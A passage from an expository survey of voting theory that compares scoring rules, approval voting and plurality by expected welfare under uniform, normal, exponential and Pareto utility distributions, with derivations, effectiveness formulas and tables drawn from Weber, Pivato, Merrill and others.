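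Utilities drawn from a distribution lie close together where its density is high. If most utilities are high, a voter's top few candidates are probably about equally good, so avoiding the bad candidates matters more than choosing among the good ones. If most utilities are low, the bottom few are about equally bad, and it matters more to find the candidate who stands out.

Their proof relies on a known theorem about order statistics, but a direct calculation also works. A number x lies between the t-th lowest of m draws and the next one up exactly when t of the draws fall below x. The average gap between the two is therefore

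C(m, t) × ∫ F(x)^t · (1 − F(x))^(m−t) dx,

where F(x) is the chance that a draw falls below x, and C(m, t) is the number of ways to choose t draws out of m. Now let p = F(x), so that dx = dp/f(x), where f is the density. The gap becomes

C(m, t) × ∫ p^t · (1 − p)^(m−t) · (1/f) dp.

Without the factor 1/f, this integral equals 1/(m + 1) for every t. Each gap is therefore a weighted average of 1/f, divided by m + 1. The weights are largest around p = t/m, so gaps higher up the ballot depend more on the density at high utilities. If f falls as utility rises, 1/f rises and the gaps widen towards the top of the ballot.

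The normal density is highest in the middle, so the gaps are widest at both ends. Pivato (2013), in *Statistical utilitarianism*, works out the case of seven candidates. Rescaled to run from 1 to 0, his scores compare with Borda's as follows:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Borda | 1 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 |

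The differences are small. With three candidates there are none, because any symmetric distribution with a finite mean puts the middle choice's average utility exactly halfway between those of the other two, which makes Borda best.

Apesteguia and colleagues mention the Cauchy distribution as another example of wide gaps at both ends, but their theorem doesn't cover it, because the Cauchy has no mean and the expected utility of a first choice would be infinite.

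Polarised voters reverse the normal pattern. Suppose each voter is equally likely to love a candidate (a utility close to 1) or hate them (close to 0). With five candidates, the best scores for first to fifth place are about 1, 0.83, 0.5, 0.17 and 0. The first two scores are similar because the voter probably loves both candidates, and the last two are similar because the voter probably hates both.

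*Optimal Social Choice Functions* (Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2012) looked for the best scores in real data instead of deriving them from a distribution. The study took eight jokes that 50,699 people had all rated, formed 100 groups of 100 raters, and searched by computer for the scores that would have elected the best-liked jokes. On a scale from 1 to 0, the best scores were 1, 0.6, 0.56, 0.52, 0.48, 0.44, 0.4, 0. This looks like an exaggerated version of the pattern for a normal distribution, with a big drop at each end. However, these scores did slightly worse than Borda on new groups of raters, which the paper attributes to mild overfitting, so the exact values are not very informative.

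### An election that depends on the tail

With three candidates, only the middle score x is left to determine. For Pareto utilities, the multiplication rule gives

x = (α − 1)/(3α − 1).

This is always below 1/3. It rises toward 1/3, the value for the exponential distribution, as α grows, and falls to 0 as α falls to 1. The best rule approaches plurality as the tail gets heavier because the average utility of a first choice grows without limit while the other two averages stay finite.

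Consider an election with 100 voters:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | A | B | C |
| 30 | B | C | A |
| 25 | C | B | A |

A gets 45 points, B gets 30 + 70x and C gets 25 + 30x. B always has more points than C, so B wins if x is above 3/14 (about 0.214) and A wins if x is below it. With Pareto utilities, x is below 3/14 when α is below 2.2.

| Distribution | x | A | B | C | Highest expected welfare |
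|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.500 | 45 | 65 | 40 | B |
| Exponential | 0.333 | 45 | 53.3 | 35 | B |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 0.250 | 45 | 47.5 | 32.5 | B |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 0.200 | 45 | 44 | 31 | A |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 0.143 | 45 | 40 | 29.3 | A |

When α is 2, electing A gives a slightly higher expected total utility than electing B, even though 55 of the 100 voters rank A last and B would beat either opponent in a two-way contest, by 55 to 45 against A and by 75 to 25 against C. If A wins instead of B, the 45 voters who rank A first gain 1.6 each on average, or 72 in total. The 30 voters who rank B first lose an average of 2 each and the other 25 lose 0.4 each, or 70 in total. A comes out ahead because many of the voters who prefer B to A are expected to care little about the choice between them.

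Someone who finds this result unacceptable could reject the Pareto assumption or the sum of utilities as a standard. The theorem assumes both, so it doesn't show which to reject.

### What the different versions assume

Pivato (2016), in *Asymptotic utilitarianism in scoring rules*, traces the idea of judging voting rules by summed utilities to Laplace in 1795, and says that Laplace also anticipated the case for Borda under uniformly distributed utilities. Weber (1978), in *Comparison of Public Choice Systems*, compared rules by their effectiveness in very large electorates with independent, uniformly distributed utilities, and found that Borda was the best scoring rule.

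Apesteguia and colleagues extended this result to any number of voters, any rule based on rankings, and any distribution with a density and a finite mean. They also assumed that utilities are never negative. This assumption isn't necessary for the welfare theorem, because adding a constant to every utility doesn't change how candidates compare, so the theorem also applies to normal utilities.

Boutilier and colleagues dropped the assumption that a voter's utilities for different candidates are independent. They require only that voters' sets of utilities are independent draws from one distribution that treats all candidates alike. The best rule still gives each place points equal to the average utility of the candidate ranked there. For example, suppose each voter draws exponential utilities and then rescales them to add up to 1. A higher utility for one candidate leaves less for the others,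 but the best rule is still the one for exponential utilities, because the total of the original draws is independent of the candidates' shares of it.

Boutilier and colleagues prove the result differently from the three steps above. They use H. P. Young's 1975 theorem that scoring rules are the only rules with four properties, and check that maximising expected welfare has all four. The first two are treating all voters alike and treating all candidates alike. The third is consistency: if two groups of voters, counted separately, have some winners in common, then those are the winners when the groups vote together. The fourth is continuity, which means that enough copies of a group with a single winner will outweigh any other group.

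These versions all imply impartial culture, but Pivato showed that the same scores work for any fixed profile, however lopsided. In his model, each voter starts with a ranking and then draws m utilities from a common distribution. The highest goes to their first choice, the next highest to their second choice, and so on. The 45-30-25 election fits this model, although impartial culture would almost never produce it in a large electorate.

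Pivato also allows for uncertainty about how to compare voters. An unknown random factor, with the same average for everyone, multiplies each voter's utilities.

| Work | Voters' utilities | Size of electorate | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber | i.i.d. uniform | very large | Borda is the best scoring rule |
| Apesteguia and colleagues | i.i.d., finite mean | any | average order statistics are the best scores |
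| Boutilier and colleagues | may be correlated between candidates, but treat them alike | any | average utility in each place is the best score |
| Pivato | drawn to fit any fixed rankings, finite variance | very large | the best scores almost always elect the best candidate |

Pivato has to assume that supporters of one candidate feel no more strongly than supporters of another. If this assumption fails, using the same set of scores for every voter is no longer best. He cites work by Semin Kim on voters whose utilities come from different distributions. In that case, the efficient ranking-based rules may give each voter a different set of scores.

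All these results also assume honest ballots. According to Pivato, Kim found that honest voting is an equilibrium under these rules when utilities are i.i.d. A voter who doesn't know which candidates are ahead gains nothing by misreporting a ranking if everyone else is honest. An opinion poll would give voters the information they need to vote tactically.

### From the best bet to the best candidate

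The rule with the highest expected welfare may still elect the wrong candidate, because actual utilities differ from their averages. In the 45-30-25 election with exponential utilities, B's expected lead over A in total welfare is 12.5, with a standard deviation of about 9.4, so A has about a 9% chance of being the better candidate. With uniform utilities, the chance is below one in a million.

If 10,000 voters split in the same proportions, the exponential lead grows a hundredfold but its standard deviation grows only tenfold, so the chance that A is better becomes negligible. More generally, Pivato proved that for a fixed profile, the probability that the right scoring rule elects the candidate with the highest welfare approaches 1 as the electorate grows.

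The theorem requires that utilities have a finite variance and that the best candidate's lead in average utility stay above some fixed amount as voters are added. Pivato shows that even without the second condition, the winner's average utility will almost certainly be within any chosen distance of the best candidate's.

The second condition fails under i.i.d. utilities. All candidates then have the same expected utility, so the lead per voter shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as fast as the random error. This is why Borda can still elect the wrong candidate in Weber's model however many people vote. The same near-ties occur in Pivato's version of the theorem for randomly drawn rankings, because he requires the distribution to treat all candidates alike, which gives them equal averages. Letting a voter's utilities be correlated doesn't avoid the near-ties, although Pivato suggests it does, so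 his version for fixed profiles is the useful one.

The finite-variance assumption excludes Pareto utilities with α of 2 or less. If voters' utilities are already on a common scale, a finite mean is enough for the averages to converge, so the conclusion still holds for α between 1 and 2. Halving the typical error takes four times as many voters when the variance is finite, but about eight times as many when α is 1.5.

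### Other standards for the best winner

Expected welfare and the chance of electing the best candidate are different standards, and they can favour different rules. Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer (2006), in *On the Justice of Voting Systems*, used the second. Suppose two voters with uniform utilities vote A, B, C and C, B, A. All three candidates have an expected welfare of 1, so Borda's three-way tie is correct by the first standard. But A and C each have a 35% chance of being the best, and B has only 30%. A rule with a middle score slightly below Borda's leaves B out of the tie, so it picks the best candidate a little more often without raising expected welfare.

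A more radical change is to stop adding up utilities. The maximin standard judges a candidate by the utility of the voter who likes them least, and maximax by the utility of the voter who likes them most. Minimums don't add up across voters as averages do, so the exact rule for maximin is more complicated. A candidate's expected lowest utility is

∫ (1 − F_1(x))^(n_1) × … × (1 − F_m(x))^(n_m) dx,

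where F_j(x) is the chance that a voter's j-th choice is worth less than x. In general, no scoring rule ranks the candidates in this order.

Apesteguia and colleagues therefore approximate the distribution for each place with an exponential that has the same mean, e_j. The lowest of several independent exponential draws is also exponential, and its rate is the sum of their rates. The expected lowest utility becomes 1/(n_1/e_1 + … + n_m/e_m), so the candidate with the smallest denominator wins, and this is again a scoring rule. Its scores are the welfare scores multiplied by e_1/e_j, which raises the scores of the middle places and moves the rule towards antiplurality. For maximax, if utilities have a maximum M, the factor is (M − e_1)/(M − e_j), which moves the rule towards plurality. With three candidates and uniform utilities on [0, 1], the middle score is 0.75 for maximin, 0.5 for welfare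 and 0.25 for maximax.

The approximation gets the directions right, but its numbers are unreliable. Adding 1 to every utility doesn't change who is worst off under any candidate, yet it lowers the approximate maximin score from 0.75 to 0.58. The approximation can also choose the wrong winner. In the 45-30-25 election with uniform utilities, a middle score of 0.25 makes B the winner, with 47.5 points to A's 45. But the maximax winner is A, whose expected highest utility is 0.993 by exact calculation, compared with 0.989 for B.

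In a large electorate, a candidate's biggest admirer is almost always someone who ranks them first, so the number of first places matters most for finding the maximax winner. The 2006 paper proves that, with three candidates and i.i.d. utilities, no scoring rule finds this winner more often than plurality. For maximin, antiplurality is nearly the best scoring rule, but never quite. In simulations of almost four million elections for each size of electorate, the best middle score with 100 voters was close to 1, the middle score antiplurality uses.

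The best scores for welfare and maximax become more alike as the tail of the utility distribution gets heavier. As α falls towards 1, a few enormous utilities make up a growing share of each candidate's total, so the best scores for welfare approach plurality too.

### Voters who like different numbers of candidates

Pivato objects that i.i.d. utilities can't describe some common kinds of disagreement. Under a symmetric heavy-tailed distribution, voters have strong feelings, but almost everyone likes about half the candidates. Under a right-skewed distribution such as the Pareto, almost everyone likes one or two candidates and dislikes the rest. But in a real electorate, one large group may like only 10% of the candidates while another is fairly happy with 60%.

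He proposes a model in which each voter has a set of liked candidates, which can be of any size. Utilities for liked candidates come from one distribution, with mean g, and utilities for the others come from a second distribution with a lower mean, b. If a out of n voters like a candidate, that candidate's expected welfare is

a·g + (n − a)·b = n·b + a·(g − b).

The best choice is therefore the candidate whom the most voters like. Approval voting, in which each voter can name any number of candidates, elects this candidate if voters name the ones they like. Pivato proves that in a large electorate, voters' average utility from the winner is almost certainly very close to the highest possible.

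In the 45-30-25 election, the best candidate depends on whether the 25 voters who rank C first also like B. If all voters like only their first choice, A is best, with 45 supporters to B's 30. If the C voters also like B, then B is best, with 55. The rankings are the same in both cases, so no scoring rule can choose the best candidate in both.

This problem arises only when the number of candidates voters like is related to which candidates they prefer. Suppose instead that half the voters with each ranking like only their first choice, and the other half like their first two. This breaks the i.i.d. assumption, but it satisfies Pivato's conditions for a fixed profile, and the best middle score is 0.5.

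Approval ballots contain information that rankings don't, so approval voting can beat the best ranking-based rule without contradicting the theorem. Pivato notes Weber's finding that with three candidates and uniform utilities, approval voting does slightly better than Borda in large electorates. But approval ballots also leave information out. Pivato's model assumes that a voter's liked candidates are all worth the same on average. If most people who like both A and B clearly prefer A, their approval ballots won't show it.

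## How much welfare do rules lose under each distribution?

The best scores for a distribution don't show how much welfare other rules lose, or how much even the best rule loses. Weber developed a measure for this purpose, which he called effectiveness. It gives a rule 0% if it does no better than picking a winner at random, and 100% if it always elects the candidate with the highest welfare:

effectiveness = (E − R)/(M − R),

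where E is the expected welfare of the elected candidate, R that of a random candidate and M that of the best candidate.

Subtracting R is essential in large electorates. With a million voters, ten candidates and i.i.d. uniform utilities, a random candidate's average utility across voters is 0.5 and the best candidate's is about 0.50044. A direct ratio of the two, like those used to measure distortion, would score random choice at 99.9%.

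### Uniform utilities

Hayes (1987), in *Efficiency Comparisons of Voting Systems with Strategic Voting*, works through the case of two candidates. Suppose there are 10,000 voters. A voter's preferred candidate is worth 2/3 on average and the other is worth 1/3. Votes split like coin tosses, so the winner gets about 5,040 on average, and the winner's expected welfare is

5,040 × 2/3 + 4,960 × 1/3 ≈ 5,013.3.

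A random candidate's expected welfare is 5,000, and the better candidate's is 5,016.3. Majority voting gains 13.3 of the possible 16.3, an effectiveness of 82%, or exactly √(2/3) in the limit.

With two candidates, no rule that treats all voters equally and all candidates equally can beat majority voting, so the missing 18% is due to the ballots, which don't record how strongly voters prefer one candidate to the other. A voter who slightly prefers A therefore cancels out one who strongly prefers B.

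For m candidates and a very large electorate, Hayes gives Weber's results as follows:

- Plurality has an effectiveness of √(3m)/(m + 1).
- Borda has an effectiveness of √(m/(m + 1)).
- If every voter must vote for exactly k candidates, effectiveness is √(3mk(m − k)/(m − 1))/(m + 1). This is highest when k is as close as possible to half of m.

The table also includes approval voting.

| Candidates | Plurality | Vote for half | Approval | Borda |
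|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6% | 81.6% | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| 3 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 87.5% | 86.6% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 89.4% |
| 5 | 64.5% | 79.1% | 86.9% | 91.3% |
| 10 | 49.8% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 95.3% |
| Limit as m grows | 0% | 86.6% | 86.6% | 100% |

(With an odd number of candidates, "half" is rounded down.)

Adding candidates helps Borda and hurts plurality. A ranking of ten candidates contains much more information about a voter's utilities than a ranking of three, and Borda uses the whole ranking, while plurality uses only the first choice.

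The election simulation library *elsim* reproduces the formulas' results for plurality, vote-for-half and Borda to within one percentage point for up to ten candidates. With 255 candidates, it gives 12.8% for plurality, compared with 10.8% from the formula. The formula assumes that each candidate gets many first places. Even with 1,000 voters, 255 candidates would average only about four each, and the distribution of such small counts is too skewed for the normal approximation to be accurate.

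### How approval voters choose

The approval figures assume that voters support every candidate whose utility is above their own average for all the candidates. Janson and Smith (2024), in *Better-than-average uniform random variables and Eulerian numbers*, explain why this makes sense for a voter who knows nothing about the other voters. One ballot matters only if two candidates are almost tied for first place. To this voter, each pair of candidates is equally likely to be in that position, with some small probability p. Approving j but not i then raises the expected utility of the result by p(U_j − U_i). Adding this up over all pairs, the contribution of approving candidate j is

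p × m × (U_j − average utility),

which is positive exactly when j is better than average.

A voter with some idea of who might win should usually compare each candidate with the expected utility of the winner instead, but this can fail. In Janson and Smith's counterexample, a voter values A at 10, B at 6 and C at 0. Exactly half of the other voters approve A but not B, half approve B but not A, and each tosses a coin to decide whether to approve C. The expected utility of the winner is 4, so the usual advice is to approve both A and B. That leaves A and B tied and the expected utility at 4. Approving only A breaks the tie and raises the expected utility to 5.

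Janson and Smith's results imply that, with ten candidates and uniform utilities, a voter approves four, five or six candidates 92% of the time. Approval voting is therefore similar to voting for half the candidates, but a little more effective because voters can put the cut-off where their own utilities divide most clearly.

### Effectiveness as a correlation

One formula covers all these results and also applies to other distributions. Take a randomly chosen voter and candidate, and let ρ be the correlation between the voter's utility for that candidate and the points the voter's ballot gives them. If utilities are i.i.d. with a finite variance and every ballot awards the same total number of points, then in a large electorate

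effectiveness = ρ × √(m/(m − 1)).

The derivation has four steps:

1. A candidate's welfare and points are both sums over many independent voters, so together they approximately follow a joint normal distribution.
2. Let σ be the standard deviation of one utility, n the number of voters, and N the average of the highest of m standard normal draws (about 1.54 for ten candidates). The best candidate's expected gain over a random one is σ√n × N.
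3. A candidate whose points are one standard deviation above expectation has welfare ρ standard deviations above expectation, on average.
4. The candidates compete for a fixed number of points, so one candidate's gain is the others' loss. This spreads their totals further apart than independent totals would be, and the winner's points are on average N × √(m/(m − 1)) standard deviations above expectation. The winner's expected welfare gain is therefore ρ × √(m/(m − 1)) × σ√n × N. Dividing by the gain in step 2 gives the formula.

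For plurality, the correlation depends only on how much better a voter's first choice is than the average candidate. If e_1 is the average utility of a first choice and μ the average of all utilities, then

effectiveness = (e_1 − μ)√m / (σ(m − 1)).

For uniform utilities, e_1 = m/(m + 1), μ = 1/2 and σ = 1/√12, which gives Weber's √(3m)/(m + 1). For Borda, the correlation between uniform utilities and points is √((m − 1)/(m + 1)). Multiplying this by √(m/(m − 1)) gives Weber's √(m/(m + 1)).

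Approval ballots don't all award the same number of points, but the formula still works if each candidate's points are measured relative to the average on that ballot. Hayes notes that Weber could not find a general formula for approval and solved only the three-candidate case. Janson and Smith's distribution for the number of approvals makes a general formula possible. This number has mean m/2 and variance m/12 when there are at least three candidates, and a voter's utility for a candidate differs from the voter's own average by (3m − 2)/(12m) on average. Putting these into the correlation gives

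effectiveness = (3m − 2) / (2√((3m − 1)(m − 1))).

With three candidates, the formula gives 7/8, which matches Weber's 87.5%. The approval figures for four or more candidates in the table above are new calculations from the same formula.

### Exponential and heavy-tailed utilities

The next table applies the correlation formula to ten candidates. Except for the uniform row, its figures are also calculated from the formula, not taken from a published study. "Best scores" is the rule that gives each place points equal to the average utility of the candidate ranked there.

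| Utilities | Antiplurality | Plurality | Borda | Best scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 49.8% | 49.8% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Normal | 54.1% | 54.1% | 93.2% | 93.8% |
| Exponential | 31.6% | 67.8% | 82.6% | 88.6% |
| Pareto, α = 4 | 22.9% | 64.6% | 66.7% | 76.4% |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 18.9% | 58.8% | 57.2% | 67.5% |
| Pareto, α = 2.5 | 14.7% | 49.9% | 46.2% | 56.0% |

The exponential figure for plurality is easy to check. With a mean of 1, the standard deviation is also 1, and a first choice among ten is worth 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10 = 2.93 on average. The formula gives (2.93 − 1) × √10/9, or 0.678. For the Pareto distribution with α = 3, the mean is 1.5, the standard deviation is 0.866, and a first choice is worth 2.95 on average, so the formula gives (2.95 − 1.5) × √10/(0.866 × 9), or 0.588.

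All six rows describe the same elections, since i.i.d. utilities always produce impartial culture. Only the welfare consequences differ.

The last column shows the most that any rule based on rankings can achieve. Under the uniform distribution, using rankings instead of utilities loses less than 5 percentage points, and choosing plurality loses another 45. Under the Pareto distribution with α = 3, using rankings loses 32 points, and choosing plurality instead of the best scores loses another 9. A better choice of rule can recover a smaller share of the total loss when the tail is heavier.

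Plurality overtakes Borda somewhere between α = 4 and α = 3, but only because Borda's effectiveness falls faster. Plurality's effectiveness is highest under the exponential and declines as the tail gets heavier, even though the best scores keep moving closer to plurality's. Under a heavy tail, most of the variation in welfare comes from a few voters who value a candidate enormously. A first place is the best available evidence of such a high utility, but it is weak evidence, because most first places come from voters with much milder preferences.

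Ranked ballots lose welfare even with two candidates, when there are no middle places to score. Majority voting then has an effectiveness of 82% under the uniform distribution, 80% under the normal, 71% under the exponential and 49% under the Pareto with α = 3.

With three candidates, approval slightly outperforms the best ranking-based rule under both the uniform and exponential distributions. Under the exponential, voting for above-average candidates has an effectiveness of 77.0%, compared with 76.4% for ranked ballots with the best scores and 75.0% for Borda.

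### Why ballots fail when α is below 2

As α falls towards 2, the variance of a Pareto utility grows without limit while the average utility at each rank stays finite. The correlation between points and utility therefore falls to zero. Below 2 the variance is infinite and the formula no longer applies, but we can still compare how fast two quantities grow with the size of the electorate.

Given the rankings, a candidate's expected welfare is their total score under the best scoring rule. When α is above 1, the scores are finite, so under impartial culture with n voters, candidates' totals typically differ by an amount proportional to √n. With three candidates and α = 1.5, for example, the best scoring rule raises expected welfare by about 2.06√n compared with picking the winner at random.

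The second is the actual gap in welfare between candidates. Among n voters, the expected number who value a given candidate at more than x is n × x^(−α), which equals 1 when x is n^(1/α). The largest utility is therefore typically around n^(1/α). When α is between 1 and 2, that size is larger than √n, and differences in total welfare grow at the same rate as the largest utilities.

Dividing the gain from the ballots by the gaps between candidates gives an effectiveness that falls in proportion to n^(1/2 − 1/α). For α = 1.5, going from a thousand voters to a million multiplies the gain by about 32 and the gaps by about 100, so effectiveness falls by more than two thirds. As the number of voters grows, effectiveness approaches zero for every rule that uses only rankings. It also approaches zero when α is exactly 2, but much more slowly, in proportion to 1/√(ln n).

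With a million voters and α = 1.5, the best candidate may be best only because one supporter values them at 10,000 or more. That supporter's ballot looks the same as that of someone who values the same favourite at 2.

This result depends on the candidates being equally good on average. If the electorate always splits 45-30-25, the best candidate's expected lead grows in proportion to n, faster than n^(1/α), so a few extreme supporters eventually stop mattering.

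### Simulations since Weber

Two simulation studies followed Weber's work. In one, *A Pragmatic Method for Evaluating Election Schemes through Simulation*, Bordley (1983) compared six election systems. According to *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman, 2015), he drew utilities from uniform and normal distributions and allowed for correlations between voters. Hayes reports that Borda generally came first, approval second and plurality third, whatever the numbers of voters and candidates. Approval got closer to Borda as the number of voters per candidate rose, and Bordley considered approval a good system for mass elections.

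For i.i.d. uniform utilities, the formulas suggest that Borda's lead over approval depends mainly on the number of candidates. In a large electorate, the lead is almost 9 percentage points with ten candidates and about 2 with four, and adding more voters doesn't close it.

Merrill (1984) simulated seven systems in *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*. One set of simulations used a "random society", which had 25 voters in the results Hayes reproduces. The first three rows below are Merrill's estimates of effectiveness, which he called social-utility efficiency. The last two are calculations for large electorates, for comparison.

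| Candidates | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, Merrill | 100% | 83.0% | 75.0% | 69.2% | 62.8% | 53.3% |
| Approval, Merrill | 100% | 95.4% | 91.1% | 89.1% | 87.8% | 87.0% |
| Borda, Merrill | 100% | 94.8% | 94.1% | 94.4% | 95.4% | 95.9% |
| Borda, Weber's formula | 81.6% | 86.6% | 89.4% | 91.3% | 93.5% | 95.3% |
| Borda, rescaled utilities | 100% | 94.9% | 94.3% | 94.5% | 95.3% | 96.2% |

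Green-Armytage and his co-authors say that Merrill generated these utilities by Weber's method, but Hayes argues that Merrill can't have used exactly the same formulation, because Weber's method gives an effectiveness of 82% for two candidates. Merrill's estimates support Hayes, because they fit the assumption that Merrill stretched each voter's uniform utilities to run from 0 for the last choice to 1 for the first. Under that assumption, measuring both utility and points relative to each voter's average gives Borda with m candidates an effectiveness of m/√((m − 1)(m + 2)), which is within 0.3 percentage points of Merrill's estimate in every column.

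Rescaling would also explain the 100% for two candidates. If every voter's preferred candidate is worth 1 and the other 0, all voters have equally strong preferences, so the majority's choice always has the highest total utility. Rescaling doesn't change the ballots, but it removes the entire 18% loss with two candidates and more than half of Borda's loss with three.

Merrill also measured how often each system elected the Condorcet winner, the candidate who would beat each of the others in a two-way vote, when there was one. With three candidates, plurality did so 79% of the time and approval 76%, although approval was far better for welfare. Under i.i.d. utilities, a Condorcet winner always has the highest expected welfare when there are two candidates, but not always when there are more, although Hayes argues that it always does. In the 45-30-25 election with Pareto utilities and α = 2,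 A had higher expected welfare than B, the Condorcet winner.

Merrill's other simulations used a spatial model, which places voters and candidates at random points and makes voters prefer candidates who are closer to them. Both sets of points came from normal distributions. With 201 voters and five candidates, effectiveness was:

| | Candidates as spread out as voters, 2 dimensions | Same, 4 dimensions | Candidates half as spread out, 2 dimensions | Same, 4 dimensions |
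|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 74% | 93% | 22% | 52% |
| Approval | 97% | 98% | 95% | 98% |
| Borda | 98% | 99% | 96% | 99% |

Borda and approval lose almost nothing here, because candidates near the centre are clearly better for the electorate and both rules favour candidates with broad support. Plurality does badly when the candidates are close together. Most voters then lie outside the group and rank the candidate on their side first, which leaves few first places for the one in the middle.

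Later studies used survey data as well as artificial utilities. *The relative efficiency of approval and Condorcet voting procedures* (Merrill and Tideman, 1991) took utilities from the "feeling thermometer" scores that Americans gave candidates in presidential election surveys from 1972 to 1984. Approval and a Condorcet method elected candidates with very similar average utility, while plurality's winners were significantly worse. Green-Armytage and colleagues measured how often each of 54 rules elected the highest-welfare candidate in three-candidate elections from six sources, including two surveys and two spatial models. Most rules had very similar scores, but plurality and antiplurality were among the few that did poorly.

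These welfare comparisons all assume honest voting. Hayes simulated small electorates in which voters know each other's preferences and vote strategically. By one of her two measures, strategic voting reversed the usual order, with plurality first, Borda second and approval last. She also showed that honest voting becomes an equilibrium as the electorate grows, so the reversal applies more to small, well-informed groups than to national elections.

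### Nearly equal candidates

Pivato objects that i.i.d. utilities make the choice of rule almost irrelevant in a large electorate. By the law of large numbers, every candidate has nearly the same average utility, so someone who cares about total welfare is practically indifferent between them.

The numbers for ten candidates and uniform utilities bear him out:

| Voters | Best candidate's average utility | Borda winner's | Plurality winner's |
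|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.589 | 0.585 | 0.544 |
| 10,000 | 0.5044 | 0.5042 | 0.5022 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50044 | 0.50042 | 0.50022 |

The row for 25 voters is approximate because it uses the large-electorate formulas. Borda is almost twice as effective as plurality in all three rows, but with a million voters its advantage is 0.0002 per person on a scale from 0 to 1.

The total gain from using Borda still rises with the electorate, from about 20 with 10,000 voters to about 200 with a million. Pivato argues for judging by the average per voter instead. He compares a traffic law that leads to 100 deaths a year in one country with another that leads to 300 in a country ten times as large. The second law is safer, although the total is higher. By this measure, the welfare lost by choosing the wrong voting rule under i.i.d. utilities shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows.

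Effectiveness percentages don't show this, because the possible gain and the achieved gain shrink together. Plurality's 49.8% therefore doesn't imply that voters lose half their welfare, or even a noticeable amount.

The percentage still indicates how well a rule extracts utilities from ballots, since it depends only on the correlation within a single voter's ballot. It also matters in practice for small groups. In a 25-member committee, Borda and plurality differ by about 0.04 per person, nearly half of what the best candidate adds over a random one.

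Hayes is only partly right to defend the use of close elections on the grounds that a lopsided election has the same winner under any rule. Plurality and Borda elect different candidates in the 45-30-25 election however many people vote, and with uniform utilities plurality's choice of A lowers welfare by 0.1 per voter. Comparisons under i.i.d. utilities leave out nearly all such cases.

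## What happens when candidates differ in strength or divide opinion?

When utilities are i.i.d., the candidates in a large electorate are almost equally good, and which one leads is a matter of chance. If one candidate has a higher average utility than the others, that candidate's lead in total welfare grows in proportion to the number of voters. Whether a voting rule then elects this candidate depends on whether the candidates differ only in strength or also in the spread or shape of voters' opinions about them.

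### Candidates who differ only in strength

Suppose each utility is a candidate's strength plus noise, the noise is i.i.d., and A is stronger than B. Every positional rule then favours A over B in a large electorate, whatever the noise looks like. The proof pairs each possible voter with an equally likely one:

1. Take any voter, Xena, and imagine another, Yves, who has the same noise for every candidate except that A's and B's noise have changed places. Both noise terms come from the same distribution, so a voter like Yves is as likely as one like Xena.
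2. Yves's utility for A is A's strength plus the noise Xena had for B. A is stronger, so this exceeds Xena's utility for B. By the same reasoning, Yves values B less than Xena values A.
3. Any other candidate whom Yves ranks above A must therefore also be above B on Xena's ballot. Yves can rank B above A, but only if Xena ranks A above B. So Yves places A at least as high as Xena places B.
4. This holds for every such pair, so for every k, A is at least as likely as B to be among a voter's top k candidates.

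The score under any positional rule is a weighted sum of these top-k counts. Borda, for example, gives a candidate one point for being ranked first, another for being in the top two, and so on. A's expected score is therefore at least as high as B's. If the noise is unbounded, so that every ballot is possible, A's expected score is strictly higher, and by the law of large numbers A becomes practically certain to lead B as voters are added. Bounded noise can produce ties. If the strengths are 10, 5 and 0 and the noise is uniform between 0 and 1, everyone votes A, B, C, and A and B tie under antiplurality.

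The proof also works for some candidates who differ in more than strength, if we swap percentiles instead of noise. If A's utility at every percentile is at least as high as B's, Yves still places A at least as high as Xena places B. This covers exponential utilities with different means, and Pareto utilities with the same α but different minimums. It doesn't cover candidates whose distribution functions cross. The problems later in this section all come from such crossings or from voters who don't share one model.

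Garg, Gelauff and colleagues (2019), in *Who is in Your Top Three?*, prove that the top-k condition is also necessary. All positional rules agree on the winner in the limit only if one candidate is strictly more likely than each rival to be in the top k, for every k smaller than the number of candidates. They call this a fairly strong condition and give a polarising candidate as a typical reason it fails.

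A similar swap gives a stronger result for particular kinds of noise. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) sets out to combine 1.3 million people's judgments about what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable crash. In this paper, A swap-dominates B if every ballot with A above B is at least as common as the same ballot with A and B exchanged. Under normal noise with equal spreads and under the Plackett–Luce model, the strongest candidate swap-dominates all the others. This candidate therefore wins or ties under every rule that treats voters alike, treats candidates alike and never penalises a candidate for moving up a ballot. Such rules include both positional rules and rules based on pairwise majorities. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the result to the exponential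 family, a broad class of distributions that includes the gamma and the Poisson.

So if candidates differ only in strength, the choice between common voting rules matters much less than under i.i.d. utilities, though it still affects how many voters it takes to get the right answer.

### How many voters it takes

In both the Plackett–Luce model with weights 3, 2 and 1 and the model of exponential utilities with means 3, 2 and 1, 60% of voters prefer A to B. The table gives the approximate number of voters needed for a 99% chance that A finishes ahead of B.

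| Rule | Plackett–Luce | Exponential utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 157 | 122 |
| Borda | 113 | 128 |
| Antiplurality | 160 | 292 |

These numbers come from a normal approximation. If A's lead over B on one ballot has mean d and standard deviation s, the required number of voters is (2.33 × s/d)². For plurality under Plackett–Luce, d is 1/6 and s is 0.90. Halving d roughly quadruples the required number of voters.

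Borda is clearly the quickest of the three rules under Plackett–Luce, but plurality is slightly quicker than Borda with exponential utilities. Voters rank strong candidates last more often with exponential utilities, so last places, which are all that antiplurality counts, are poorer evidence of weakness.

Garg and colleagues give a guarantee that doesn't rely on an approximation. Suppose voters each approve their top k candidates, a fraction a of them approve A but not B, and a smaller fraction b approve B but not A. The chance that B ties with or overtakes A after n voters is then at most

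(1 − (√a − √b)²)^n.

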